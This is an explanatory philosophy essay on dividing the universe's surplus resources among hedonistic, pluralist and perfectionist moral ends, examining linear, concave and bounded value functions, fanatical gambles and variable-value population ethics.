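# Splitting Surplus Resources Between Rival Moral Ends After Humans Are Provided For

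## The resources left after humans are provided for, and three rival uses

Philosophers who write about the far future have to ask what a civilisation should do with its surplus, meaning the matter, energy and space it could reach beyond what humans need to live long, free and happy lives. One option is to devote the whole surplus to whichever moral end seems most likely to be right. Another is to divide it among rival ends, such as pleasure, a mixture of goods like friendship and knowledge, and the highest development of minds and their achievements. The most likely users of the surplus are digital minds, which run on computer hardware and may have moral status, meaning that their interests would matter for their own sake.

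### How much there is

Space is expanding, and galaxies beyond a certain distance recede too fast for anything launched from Earth to reach them. The part of the universe we can reach is called the affectable universe. The philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse estimate in *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay in MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025), that it contains about 20 billion galaxies and 10²² stars. A society that filled the Milky Way would be using one in 20 billion of the galaxies within its reach.

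MacAskill and Moorhouse think that people will probably settle other star systems if humanity survives, and that the first wave of settlers may capture nearly all the resources anyone will ever get. If they are right, a fairly early generation could permanently decide how the surplus is used, perhaps without thinking much about it.

### Why humans need so little of it

The best-known argument that humans could live very well on a small share of resources comes from Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom's *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020). Human biology limits how long people can live, how much joy they can feel and how many children they can raise, so past some point extra wealth does very little for them. Digital minds would face looser limits. Anyone with spare hardware could copy one in moments. It might think thousands or even millions of times faster than a brain, and so fit centuries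 of experience into a year. It could also need less energy. In one of their illustrations, the energy that sustains a human for a month sustains ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as much life. Shulman and Bostrom use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that turns resources into well-being with superhuman efficiency.

They then compare three policies: giving everything to humans, giving everything to super-beneficiaries, or giving super-beneficiaries 99.99% and humans 0.01%. A total utilitarian, who ranks outcomes by the sum of well-being in them, would prefer the policy that leaves humans nothing, and would rate the 99.99% split about 99.99% as good. From an ordinary human point of view, the same split may be at least 90% as desirable as humans getting everything. The 90% figure is a judgement based on the expectation that digital minds will make the world many orders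 of magnitude richer than it is today. The size of the human share helps explain it. By MacAskill and Moorhouse's count, 0.01% of the affectable universe is two million galaxies, or more than a hundred million stars for each person now alive.

Shulman and Bostrom give four reasons to favour the lopsided division before anyone knows which side would otherwise win. It hedges against moral error, respects the fact that people hold different moral views, makes game-theoretic sense for parties who each risk losing everything, and is politically realistic. They think the harder problem comes later, when digital minds vastly outnumber humans and some institution has to keep either side from overriding the other's interests.

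An Effective Altruism Forum post, *Questions about and Objections to* Shulman and Bostrom's paper, complains that they assume hardware costs will fall but never argue for it. The complaint seems fair, but its effect here is limited, because how small the human share is depends mostly on how quickly humans run out of uses for wealth, and much less on exactly how cheap digital minds turn out to be.

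Bostrom had suggested an even more uneven division six years earlier, in chapter 13 of his book *Superintelligence*. Häggström (2014), *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, a blog post by the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, reproduces the passage, which later writers have tended to shorten. Bostrom asks what would happen if people told a superintelligent AI to do whatever is morally right, and hedonistic utilitarianism, on which the right act is always the one that produces the greatest balance of pleasure over suffering, turned out to be true. The AI might convert everything within reach into hedonium, the arrangement of matter that yields the most pleasure per unit of resources. Human brains produce far less pleasure per unit, so everyone would probably die. Bostrom suggests converting "everything except a small preserve, say the Milky Way". A hundred billion galaxies would still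 become hedonium (he uses a larger count than MacAskill and Moorhouse), while humans and animals would have one galaxy in which to thrive for billions of years. He says he would be inclined to prefer this.

Bostrom gives the other galaxies to hedonium only on the assumption that hedonistic utilitarianism is true, so his passage is no evidence that he thinks hedonium is the best use of them. Baum and Owe (2022), in *Earth-Cosmos Binary*, leave out this assumption when they describe him as advocating the proposal.

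Häggström objects to the reserve itself. He argues that what happens in the other galaxies is the same either way, so it cannot bear on the choice about this one, where the reserve might mean 10²⁴ thriving beings instead of 10⁴⁵ even happier ones. He compares excusing that loss because it is small "in fractional terms" to excusing a murder because seven billion other people are still alive. He admits that he shares Bostrom's preference for the reserve, but he disputes the claim that this preference is consistent with giving morality great weight.

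The objection works against a decider who is certain of hedonistic utilitarianism. To that person, every galaxy counts the same whatever the others contain, so the reserve is simply a loss. Bostrom partly concedes this when he says that preferring the reserve means not putting moral permissibility above everything else. The case for a reserve therefore has to come from outside the theory, such as from doubt about whether it is true, the claims of people who reject it, or a wish to go on living. Any division of the surplus among moral ends will need the same kind of support, because each end, taken alone, is best served by getting the whole surplus.

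### What the division leaves undecided

Seth Baum and Andrea Owe, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, work out the general form of such proposals. Their Earth-Cosmos Binary preserves Earth and some region around it for existing life and turns the rest of the accessible cosmos into whatever has the most moral value. They illustrate the choice with a genie that can do anything the laws of physics allow but cannot reason morally, so whoever makes the wish has to name the goal. Baum and Owe defend the binary without specifying that goal, which could be a single value, such as happiness, or a combination of several.

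If humans take 0.01% of resources, the question of how to use the other 99.99% remains open, and it is harder to settle than the human share. The human share is easy to grant because it leaves almost everything for other uses. But if a hedonist, a pluralist and a perfectionist divide the surplus equally, each gives up two-thirds of it. How bad that loss is for each of them depends on whether they think the ten-billionth galaxy adds as much value as the first.

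### Three ends, and a galaxy for each

The hedonistic end is to use the resources to produce as much pleasure, net of pain, as possible. It follows from ethical hedonism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* entry defines as the claim that only pleasure has value and only pain has disvalue. Jeremy Bentham is its classic defender.

The word "hedonium" comes from Shulman's 2012 blog post *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, which describes what a hedonist's galaxy would look like. The Sun puts out vastly more energy than all life on Earth uses, and very efficient computers could run copies of animal nervous systems on far less energy than the animals need. Programmers could then strip the software down to whatever features produce the most pleasure. Stars across the galaxy would power hardware running the same blissful process again and again. MacAskill and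 Moorhouse suggest that the unit might be one short, simple experience on a computer the size of a sugar cube. Shulman concludes that human and animal life would add almost nothing to the total pleasure.

He also names the opposite of hedonium, "dolorium", which produces the most pain per unit of energy. Net pleasure is roughly the amount of hedonium times its yield, minus the amount of dolorium times its yield. He expects the two yields to be equal by default, since the evolutionary pressures that made human pain so sharp would not apply to minds that people design from scratch. If so, a future with only moderately more hedonium than dolorium would still have large net pleasure.

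A pluralist wants several distinct goods together, such as happiness, knowledge, friendship and freedom. This is close to an objective list theory of well-being, on which some things make a person's life better regardless of how they feel about them. The pluralist's galaxy is more like a civilisation, whose minds know one another over very long periods, understand a great deal, and choose their own projects. Shulman and Bostrom speculate that designers could break friendship down into loyalty, mutual understanding and shared history, then recombine these parts more efficiently, so that digital minds might have more and deeper friendships than any human.

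The word "together" in the definition can be a demanding requirement. A pluralist who adds up the goods can make up for a shortage of freedom with more happiness, but one who multiplies them cannot. MacAskill and Moorhouse give six scores between 0 and 1, five of them high and one of them 0.03. The average is 0.78, but the product is 0.021. If variety is one of the factors being multiplied, a galaxy of happy and free clones might be worth very little.

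The perfectionist end is the fullest development of capacities and the highest achievements, valued for their own sake. Shulman and Bostrom cite an account by the philosophers Thomas Hurka and John Tasioulas on which an achievement is better the more it comes from practical reason, and the best achievements meet hard goals through plans with nested sub-plans. Digital minds that never lose motivation could carry this very far. A few enormous minds in a galaxy might spend a billion years on a single body of mathematics, or compose works that no smaller mind could follow. They might also experience plenty of frustration. Shulman and Bostrom also discuss flourishing in Aristotle's sense, the realisation of a being's essential nature, but admit that it is less clear what radically superhuman flourishing would be.

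Others have proposed different ends. Some environmental ethicists think natural cosmic processes are valuable in themselves and would leave the rest of the universe as it is. Baum and Owe doubt that this value outweighs the value of what people could put there instead. The theory that well-being consists in getting what one wants doesn't specify a use for the surplus, because the use depends on what the designers make the new minds want. Shulman and Bostrom point out that a mind could want nothing more than for there to be at least fourteen stars.

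### Why the ends agree today and later come apart

A hedonist, a pluralist and a perfectionist who each had a charity budget today would probably spend it on similar things. Health, money and education make people happier and also help them learn, keep friends, run their own lives and accomplish something. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that the things on a typical objective list mostly improve people's experience too, so even direct spending on friendship or knowledge would tend to please the hedonist.

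Pleasure evolved to get animals to do useful things, and its supply is limited. The pleasure of food depends on hunger, and boredom and tolerance reduce nearly every other pleasure. A person who wants to be happy for decades more or less needs company and something to do. Pleasure comes with these other goods because of how human brains happen to work, and a designer of digital minds could separate them.

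MacAskill and Moorhouse explain the agreement with an analogy from mathematics, in which many different curves can pass through the same few points and then diverge widely. Theories of well-being agree about ordinary lives because they all have to fit people's intuitions about them, but they can disagree sharply about newly designed minds, which are far from ordinary. A designer could make a being that is always blissful but has no friends, knowledge or freedom, which MacAskill and Moorhouse call a "happiness machine". A pluralist could see a universe full of happiness machines as the loss of almost everything worthwhile, while a hedonist could see a universe of striving, learning and friendship as a colossal waste of material that might have supported happiness machines.

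Another objection in the Effective Altruism Forum post on Shulman and Bostrom is that a mind that never tires of pleasure might not work properly, because it could get stuck repeating the same enjoyable experience forever. This case shows how widely hedonists and perfectionists disagree. A perfectionist would call the mind ruined, and an engineer who wants a capable assistant would call it defective, but the post allows that it may still be a super-beneficiary for a hedonist.

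### One best guess or a division

Nobody has settled which of these ends is right, and a careful person will give each some credence, meaning a degree of belief between 0 and 1. Suppose someone gives 0.4 to the theory behind the hedonistic end, 0.35 to the pluralist one and 0.25 to the perfectionist one. A best-guess allocation gives the whole surplus to the end with the highest credence, so all 20 billion galaxies become hedonium (leaving aside the small human share). By this person's own estimate, there is a 60% chance that this is the wrong end. A split in proportion to credence would give the three ends eight, seven and five billion galaxies. Whichever end is right would then get at least a quarter of the surplus, but no more than 40%.

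Proportional shares are only one way to split resources, and uncertainty alone does not show that splitting is correct. Shulman and Bostrom notice this in a similar case, the choice between existing humans and new super-beneficiaries. They write that, depending on how one handles moral uncertainty, it might be best to spend everything on super-beneficiaries even if one thinks this is probably not the best use, because so much would be at stake if it were. They find it more plausible that one should set some resources aside for humans. Both conclusions depend on more than which theory is most likely.

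It also matters whether one agent or many people are deciding. Häggström imagines Bostrom alone at a keyboard, unsure what is right, writing the last lines of a superintelligence's program. Only the first of Shulman and Bostrom's four reasons, the hedge against moral error, directly concerns someone in that position. Their other reasons concern many people who disagree, some of whom may have no doubts. (Their term "moral pluralism" refers to this variety of opinion in a society, not to the pluralist end.) The lone agent and the group might both arrive at the same eight, seven and five billion galaxies, but they would need different arguments. A lone programmer who became certain that only pleasure matters would no longer have a reason to split the galaxies, but people who are each certain of a different end would still have to find some way of sharing them.

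## Linear, concave and bounded value in resources

A hedonist who gets a third of the surplus may lose two-thirds of the value she could have had from all of it, or almost none. This depends on the shape of her value function, which assigns a value to each amount of resources. Below, v(r) is the most value, judged by one moral end, that anyone could get from an amount of resources r. Someone who wastes resources gets less than v(r), whatever the function's shape.

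### Four shapes

Value is linear when v(r) is a fixed multiple of r, so that doubling the resources doubles the value. It is concave when each further unit adds less than the one before. The logarithm, v(r) = log r, is a standard example. Going from one galaxy to two adds about 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), and so does going from ten billion to twenty billion. Because every doubling adds this same amount, log r has no upper bound.

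In the bounded function v(r) = 1 − e^(−r/k), where r is resources, the constant k sets how quickly value approaches its upper limit of 1, which it never reaches. Value is 0.63 when r equals k and 0.993 when r is five times k. Doubling r multiplies value by 1 + e^(−r/k), which is almost 2 when r is a tiny fraction of k and barely above 1 when r is many times k. Value is superlinear when it grows faster than resources do, as in v(r) = r², where doubling the resources quadruples the value.

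The table applies the four formulas to a three-way split of 20 billion galaxies. Here k is one billion galaxies, and log r is zero at one galaxy.

| Shape | v(r) | What doubling r does | Value of a third of the galaxies, as a share of the value of all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | r | Doubles value | 33% |
| Concave without a ceiling | log r | Adds 0.69 | 95% |
| Bounded | 1 − e^(−r/k) | Multiplies value by 1 + e^(−r/k) | 99.9% |
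| Superlinear | r² | Quadruples value | 11% |

The bounded row depends heavily on k. With k at a trillion galaxies, the same formula gives 34%, nearly the linear answer. A ceiling on value makes the loss from sharing small only if the ceiling is low enough for the available resources to get near it.

In *No Easy Eutopia*, MacAskill and Moorhouse set aside superlinear functions and concave functions without a ceiling. Someone with a superlinear function would accept a high risk of extinction for a chance to settle space slightly faster, which MacAskill and Moorhouse find very implausible. They think that concave functions without a ceiling have nearly all the problems of bounded functions and also the problems of linear ones.

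### Reading the curve from gambles

It is not obvious what it means to call one future twice as good as another. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the phrase a meaning through choices under risk, using a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Suppose a moral view ranks all prospects, where a prospect is a list of possible outcomes with their probabilities. The ranking must meet four conditions:

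- It compares every pair of prospects (completeness).
- If A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C (transitivity).
- In that case some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B (continuity).
- Mixing the same chance of some third thing into two prospects never changes which is better (independence).

There is then a function v such that one prospect is better than another just when its expected v is higher. We only have to choose the zero and the unit of v. MacAskill and Moorhouse put extinction at 0 and a "best feasible future", one at about the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, at 1. The value of some other future is the probability p that makes a gamble between the best feasible future (with probability p) and extinction (otherwise) exactly as good as getting that other future for certain.

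The same method can compare a guaranteed ten billion galaxies with a gamble between all twenty billion and none. The two are equally good when the chance of winning is 50% under a linear function, 25% under r², and 99.995% under the bounded function from the table. Under log r, no chance short of certainty is high enough, because log r falls without limit as r approaches zero.

Suppose someone holds r and can stake all of it on a fair coin, for double or nothing. If her value function is linear, the bet has an expected value of ½ × 2r = r, the same as keeping what she has, so any edge in her favour makes it worth taking. If her function is 1 − e^(−r/k), the bet is worth ½(1 + e^(−r/k)) times the value of what she has. This is always a loss, so she refuses. To accept, she would need about a 73% chance of winning if she holds k, and about a 99.3% chance if she holds 5k.

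Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) say in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* that most people would much rather be sure of having power over one life, their own, than take a 10% chance of power over ten lives and a 90% chance of power over none. The expected number of lives is one either way, so the preference implies that power over the first life matters more to these people than power over the tenth.

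These questions can easily measure the wrong thing. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, mentions straw polls in which people generally declined a 50–50 chance of either death or an indefinitely long life of the best possible experiences. They may have declined because they did not want to die, in which case their answers would not show how good the long life would be. The method also ranks prospects only by how good they are. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that someone could think a gamble with other people's lives better than the safe option and still think it wrong to take. Views on which some pairs of outcomes cannot be compared have no curve of this kind.

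### Where "satiable" comes from

In *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification* (2014), a paper about which goals to give a superintelligent AI, Bostrom describes some parts of human values as "highly resource-satiable", citing a 2010 manuscript by Shulman. His example is an AI that wants paperclips and controls 10¹¹ galaxies. Its designers have also given it a small second goal that AIs elsewhere in the universe could help fulfil, so it offers them some influence over its galaxies in exchange. A few of those AIs care a little about humans. Bostrom calculates that 1% of 1% of 1% of what the paperclip AI is willing to trade away would still give humanity a thousand galaxies. His own formula gives about a hundred, because the AI would trade away 10⁸ galaxies, not the 10⁹ he states. Even a hundred galaxies is far more than humans need to live well.

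He contrasts such values with hedonistic utilitarianism, under which one more happy mind adds the same value whether ten or ten billion others already exist. Here, an end is satiable if a small share of the available resources nearly fulfils it, and insatiable if every further unit matters about as much as the one before.

Whether an end is satiable depends on how much there is to share as well as on the shape of its value curve. Bostrom and colleagues imagine an economy so large that 5% of its output would give every human $40,000 a year and excellent healthcare, which they estimate would require 50 to 75 times the world output of 2017. They say it hardly matters whether a poor state gives away 0.1% of its income or nothing, since neither would achieve much, but for an extremely rich state the step from nothing to 0.1% could matter more than the step from 0.1% to 10%. They conclude that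 in a very rich future it would be especially desirable to give at least a small fraction of the resources to any resource-satiable value that has a little support and no direct opposition.

### A second house and a second happy galaxy

Houses have diminishing usefulness to a family. A second house does much less for them than the first did, because they already have shelter. The materials in the second house may still have as much moral value as those in the first, since another family could move in and gain as much as the first family did. Adding others who benefit would be very easy with digital minds, because once a mind has all the resources it can use, a copy of it could run on energy from the next star.

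Diminishing moral value is a much stronger claim. Imagine two galaxies full of equally happy people. Someone who holds this claim thinks the second galaxy adds less good than the first, although nobody in it is any worse off. *Beyond Existential Risk* contains a simple formula for a view of this kind, bounded total utilitarianism:

V(o) = f(v₁(o) + v₂(o) + … + vₙ(o))

Here vᵢ(o) is the well-being of individual i in outcome o, and f is a function that always rises but never passes some ceiling. Everyone's well-being enters the sum at full weight, and f then flattens the total.

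Resources can also become more useful with scale. A larger civilisation gains from specialisation and trade, so two star systems might support more than twice as much as one. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that such practical effects even out at very large scales, where the universe looks much the same everywhere. If they are right, any curvature over billions of galaxies must come from the moral view itself.

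The way people spend money is weak evidence about that curvature. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a model in which a person's satisfaction is f(x) + g(y), where x is spending on herself and y is spending on moral goods. If f flattens out and g stays roughly linear, then a person who gets rich enough will put nearly every further dollar into moral goods, even if she cares about them only slightly. But the satisfaction from some selfish spending does not flatten out. A person might want to live as long as possible or collect as many galaxies as she can. If many people each want to be the richest person alive, no amount of resources will satisfy them all. People may also be wrong about what is morally good, and might spend their last trillion dollars on endless temples to a god who doesn't exist.

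### Why each galaxy might count the same

The main argument for linear value is that what happens in one galaxy doesn't affect the value of what happens in another. Suppose we divide the future into n parcels of space and time. Value is separable if the total is a sum, v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ, in which each term depends only on what happens in its own parcel. If the parcels are alike and people use them equally well, then n parcels are worth n times as much as one, so value is linear. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that only linear views are separable in this way, and only at large enough scales. The restriction to large scales allows for goods like friendship or a shared culture, whose value depends on several people being in the same place.

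If value is not linear in resources, the worth of what we do here depends on how much good exists elsewhere. A different bounded curve, v(r) = r/(r + k), reaches half its ceiling when r equals k. Let k be 1, and suppose we can have one unit of good for certain or a 60% chance of two units. In an otherwise empty universe the sure unit is worth 0.5 and the gamble 0.4, so we should take the sure unit. Now suppose astronomers discover that distant aliens, whom we will never meet, already have 100 units. Both options now add less value than before, but the gamble adds about 19% more than the sure unit, so we should switch to it even though nothing about our own galaxies has changed.

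*Beyond Existential Risk* treats it as absurd that the happiness of ancient societies or alien civilisations should bear on what it is best to do today. The objection is strong for anyone who thinks value is located in particular lives. It is weaker for someone who values variety, because how much variety a new galaxy adds depends on what the others contain.

### Tiny chances of vast value

Those who favour a ceiling on value usually point to the gambles that would be worth taking if value were linear. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a "common-sense utopia" within our solar system, with a hundred billion people at any one time, all wonderfully happy and free, in a society that has ended war and nearly all suffering. If value is linear in resources, a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is vastly better than a guarantee of this utopia. The near-best future would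 use about 10²² stars, so the gamble gives an expected 10¹⁷ stars. Any chance above about one in 10²² would beat the guarantee, even if the utopia used the Sun as well as the near-best future uses each of its stars.

A similar result follows from a series of bets that each look reasonable. Imagine a civilisation that holds one galaxy and can stake everything on a 51% chance of doubling it. With linear value the bet is slightly favourable, and so is each later bet on the same terms. Thirty-four wins in a row would bring it to about 17 billion galaxies, most of what it could ever reach. The chance of winning all 34 is about one in nine billion, and otherwise it ends up with nothing. The expected number of galaxies is 1.96, so under linear value, taking all 34 bets is almost twice as good as keeping the one galaxy, despite near-certain ruin.

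Philosophers call a view fanatical if, for any guaranteed good and any probability above zero, some prize would be large enough to make the gamble better. The St Petersburg game is an extreme example. A player tosses a coin until it lands heads and wins 2 units if that happens on the first toss, 4 if on the second, 8 if on the third, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected payoff, so the total is infinite, and someone who values units linearly should give up any finite number of them to play. Bounded value prevents this because if no outcome can be worth more than M, a chance p of any prize is worth at most p × M, which falls below the value of any guaranteed good once p is small enough.

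Bounded value has the opposite problem. Suppose k in 1 − e^(−r/k) is one star system's worth of good lives, and a civilisation already fills five such systems. It has 99.3% of the maximum possible value. Under this function, it should turn down a gamble with a 99% chance of extending equally good lives to all 10²² stars and a 1% chance of extinction. Many people who dislike the linear answer will think this is too cautious.

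A person could also reject the gambles without giving up linear value. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that a linear view is a claim about which prospects are better, so it can be combined with a rule against taking fanatical gambles. A ceiling on value is needed only if the gambles are no better than the safe option, and intuitions about what to choose don't settle that.

### The rest of the universe

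The most natural ceiling on value is one on the value of the whole universe, since morality seems to be about how good things are overall. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that this ceiling changes very little in practice. On leading cosmological theories, the observable universe is a tiny part of the whole, which might even be infinite. If so, there are very probably many alien civilisations that we will never reach, and the good that already exists or will exist without us, T, is enormous. Our civilisation can add at most some amount X, which is tiny by comparison. A smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough stretch, so value rises almost in proportion to what we add between T and T + X.

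The curve r/(r + k) shows the effect. Let k equal X, the total resources we control. In an otherwise empty universe, using all of our resources well is 1.5 times as good as using half of them, so we would need a 67% chance of winning to justify giving up a guaranteed half for a chance at the whole. Suppose instead that the rest of the universe contains 999 times as much good as we could ever add. Using all of our resources well then adds 1.999 times as much value as using half, and a chance of about 50.03% is enough. In that universe, someone who thinks total value is bounded should take almost the same gambles with galaxies as someone who thinks it is unbounded, and should find a third of the surplus worth only about a third as much as the whole.

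This argument works only if the stretch is short compared with the distance over which the curve bends, and a large background does not guarantee this for every curve. With 1 − e^(−r/k), adding x to a background of T produces a gain of e^(−T/k) × (1 − e^(−x/k)). The background shrinks every gain by the same factor, which cancels out of any comparison between gambles. A person with a small k would therefore turn down a double-or-nothing bet just as firmly with a large background as with none. The function tanh, which *Beyond Existential Risk* offers as an example of a bounded curve, behaves in nearly the same way once the total is large.

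The exception does little to help the defender of a ceiling. If T is only a hundred times k, the shrinking factor is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, so everything our civilisation could ever do would be worth almost nothing. That is an odd result for a view whose appeal was that one flourishing solar system might already be most of what we could hope for. The better reply is to doubt that aliens exist. If Earth is the only place where anyone will ever live, T is close to zero and the argument fails.

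### Counting only the difference we make

The other option is a difference-making view, which puts the ceiling on the difference that humanity makes to the value of the universe and ignores value elsewhere. The ceiling must also be low enough for us to get near it with the resources within our reach, or the view will again be linear in practice. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that only views of this kind let a civilisation get most of the achievable value from a small part of its resources, and even then it depends on how the views combine goods with bads.

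They also report the serious objection that difference-making views with a ceiling violate stochastic dominance. They trace this objection to *On the desire to make a difference*, by Hilary Greaves, Teruji Thomas, Andreas Mogensen and MacAskill himself. One option stochastically dominates another if, for every level of value, it gives at least as high a chance of the universe turning out at least that good, and for some level a higher chance. The principle is that a dominating option is better. This is hard to deny, since the dominating option is at least as likely to meet any standard one sets for the universe.

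An example shows how the violation arises. Suppose an unsettled question about physics has two equally likely answers. On the first, distant aliens fail to develop and contribute nothing. On the second, they flourish and contribute 10 units of value. We can choose between two projects. The steady project adds 5 units either way, so the universe ends up with 5 or 15. The risky project adds 16 units on the first answer and nothing on the second, so the universe ends up with 16 or 10. The risky project dominates because its worse total (10) beats the steady project's worse total (5), and its better total (16) beats the steady project's better total (15).

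Suppose the value of the difference we make, D, is given by the bounded function 1 − e^(−D/5). The steady project makes a difference of 5 for certain, which is worth 0.63. The risky project has an even chance of making a difference of 16 or 0, which gives it an expected value of 0.48. The difference-making view therefore ranks the steady project higher, although the universe as a whole has better prospects under the risky one. This violation of dominance requires both a focus on our own difference and a curved value function. With linear value, the project with the larger expected difference always has the larger expected total. Bounding the value of the whole universe also avoids the violation, because any function that rises with the total respects dominance.

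Someone could accept this result and say that what matters is how well humanity does with its own share. People reason this way about their own lives, and it is coherent to want to have achieved something. But this is harder to defend as a view of what makes the universe better. The person who chooses the steady project in the example gives up a better outlook for everyone so that she can be sure some of the good came from us.

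### When a linear end may run short of uses

Even someone whose value is linear in resources might not want ever more galaxies. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention this as a possible counterargument to their own view but do not pursue it. A classical utilitarian might try to maximise the probability of creating infinite value, perhaps through physics we don't yet understand. If any chance of infinite value outweighs every finite amount, she should rank options by that probability. Since a probability can't exceed 1, she would act as if her value were bounded in resources. The first few galaxies she used to research that physics might raise the probability a great deal, and the last billion hardly at all.

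Another possibility is trade with civilisations too far away to contact. In acausal trade, each party does something the other would want because it expects the other, reasoning in the same way, to return the favour. Bostrom designs a goal especially suited to this, an AI that wants one small data file to exist in every region of the universe the size of the one we can observe. It can satisfy this wish at home by storing one megabyte, so the rest of its galaxies are useful to it only for trade. A hedonist, by contrast, can always turn another galaxy into pleasure herself. But if distant civilisations would produce more pleasure in return than she could make at home, trade would be her best use of a galaxy, and each further galaxy might bring less in return once she had made the best trades.

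Bostrom thinks that theories which add up value across minds probably stay insatiable even with infinite resources. Otherwise they would give no guidance in an infinite world, and they might give none now, since anyone should allow some chance that our world is infinite. This is a good reason for a utilitarian to hope that her theory can rank infinite outcomes, but it doesn't show that the theory can do so.

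## Whether hedonistic, pluralist and perfectionist ends can be satiated

Hedonists believe that only pleasure is good and only pain is bad, but this doesn't settle whether a second blissful galaxy would add as much value as the first. They also need a rule for combining the pleasures of many minds into one value for the whole. Hurka (1982) points out in *Average Utilitarianisms* that classical utilitarians add value both across people and across years. A hedonist could instead average over people, or count each extra person for a little less, without changing her view of what makes a life good. Pluralists and perfectionists must also choose a rule, and that choice usually affects the shape of their value function more than their choice of end does.

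### Pleasure

The survey article *Population Ethics* gives the value of a world on the total view as N × Q, where N is the number of people and Q is their average well-being. If every galaxy supports the same number of equally blissful minds, doubling the galaxies doubles N and leaves Q unchanged, so value is linear in the number of galaxies. It is also linear on a critical-level theory, N × (Q − α), where a life improves the world only to the extent that its well-being exceeds α. A hedonist who accepts such a theory may prefer fewer and happier minds, but she will still value the twenty-billionth galaxy of them as much as the first.

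On the average view, value is just average well-being, so more minds at the same level add nothing. Suppose a hundred billion people have lived so far with an average well-being of 1, and a blissful digital mind has a well-being of 100. Ten trillion of these minds would bring the average over everyone to 99. Even if each used as much power as a human body, together they would need far less than a billionth of the Sun's output. An averaging hedonist could therefore get almost everything she wants from one star.

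Two things could make her insatiable again. First, larger minds might be capable of far greater pleasure. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the joy of love. MacAskill and Moorhouse quote him and suspect he was exaggerating, but say that nobody knows how much pleasure more complex and powerful minds could feel. If bliss kept rising with size, she would want to put the surplus into a few enormous minds. Second, she might average over the whole universe, including a vast population beyond our reach. Each blissful mind we add would then raise the average by almost the same tiny amount, and her curve would be nearly straight, as with the ceilings on total value in the last section.

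Few philosophers accept the average view. On this view, a world with one person in agony improves if we add a million people in very slightly milder agony, and one extremely happy person is better than ten billion who are almost as happy. The second result would leave most of the surplus unused.

Variable-value views are a compromise on which adding people matters more when there are few of them. Hurka (1983), in *Value and population size*, starts from this common belief. Sider (1991), in *Might Theory X Be a Theory of Diminishing Marginal Value?*, explains Hurka's comparison with animal species, whose last few members we go to great lengths to save because there are so few. The simplest formula is Q × f(N), where f rises with population by ever smaller steps towards a ceiling. Its main attraction is avoiding what Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, the claim that for any population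 of very happy people, some much larger population whose lives are all barely worth living would be better.

Sider gives a formula that makes the ceiling easy to see. He lists everyone whose life is worth living, from the best off down, and divides the well-being of each by a growing power of some number r slightly above 1:

u₁ + u₂/r + u₃/r² + …

People with bad lives get a similar list of their own. If everyone has well-being u, the sum cannot exceed u/(1 − 1/r). If r is a trillionth above 1, the sum follows the bounded curve 1 − e^(−N/k) from the last section, with k equal to a trillion lives, so a hedonist who accepts this view is satiable. If r is much closer to 1, k could exceed the number of minds the surplus can support, and she would be insatiable. A variable-value view therefore settles whether a hedonist is satiable only if it specifies how quickly extra lives lose value.

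Dean Spears and Orri Stefánsson have tried to estimate that figure. In *Calibrating variable-value population ethics* (2021), they assume that adding someone whose life is excellent by present standards never makes the world worse. Their example is a professor in a rich country. They also assume that the future will be long and much better than the past. The formula Q × f(N) shows why these assumptions matter. Adding a professor with well-being y to a happier population lowers the average by about (Q − y)/N and raises f by about f′(N). The addition does no harm only if

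N × f′(N)/f(N) ≥ 1 − y/Q.

The left side is the percentage by which f rises when the population rises by 1%. If the average life over all of history will be a hundred times better than a professor's, that percentage must be at least 0.99. Because f never gets steeper as the population grows, it must then be almost a straight line up to N. A third of the population would be worth between 33.3% and 34% as much as the whole population.

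Spears and Stefánsson (2024), in *What calibrating variable-value population ethics suggests*, accordingly find that two leading variable-value views become "nearly totalist" when fitted to plausible facts. This matters for dividing the surplus because the views that seemed to make hedonism satiable need almost as many galaxies as the total view. The argument depends on how good the future will be. If the average life will be only twice as good as a professor's, the percentage need only be 0.5, which leaves room for a strongly curved f. Someone could also accept that adding the professor makes things worse, though this is hard to believe of a person who is glad to be alive and harms no one.

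Sider's formula escapes this calibration because adding a good life always increases its total. But it gives the most weight to whoever is best off, so it can rank an unequal population above an equal one of the same size with more well-being. Sider doesn't endorse it. Yew-Kwang Ng also has reservations about the theory he devised. In *What Should We Do About Future Generations?* (1989), he describes a version of utilitarianism that dampens total well-being as numbers grow, but he thinks the total view is right for impartial comparisons. He would allow the dampened version only where people are trading off the good of future generations against their own interests. That exception seems not to apply to the surplus, which is by definition what remains after humans have enough.

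James Hudson (1987), in *The diminishing marginal value of happy people*, rejects all of these compromises. Sider retells Hudson's example of creating a happy hermit who never meets anyone. On Hurka's theory, whether this is an improvement can depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were. Beckstead (2013) also argues against diminishing value, which he counts among the strongest objections to his thesis about the importance of the far future. A hedonist who finds these criticisms convincing will go back to adding up happiness, and will want as many galaxies as possible.

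### When suffering counts in full

Most defenders of a ceiling on happiness don't want extra suffering to stop mattering. But if only happy lives add less value as their number grows, a civilisation can go from good to bad just by growing. Suppose the ceiling is a trillion happy lives, and one life in a million is as bad as the others are good. At a million trillion lives, there are a trillion bad ones, which cancel all the good. Every further galaxy with the same proportion of bad lives makes things worse. *Population Ethics* reports that Parfit called a conclusion of this kind absurd.

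MacAskill and Moorhouse find a similar problem even if suffering also has a ceiling. If one flourishing solar system gets more than halfway to the upper limit on goods, and one solar system of bads gets just as far towards an equal limit on bads, then a civilisation spread over 10²² stars could lose more than half of the achievable value because one part in 10²² went wrong. A person with this view needs very few galaxies to get most of the available good, but she needs almost nothing to go wrong in any galaxy.

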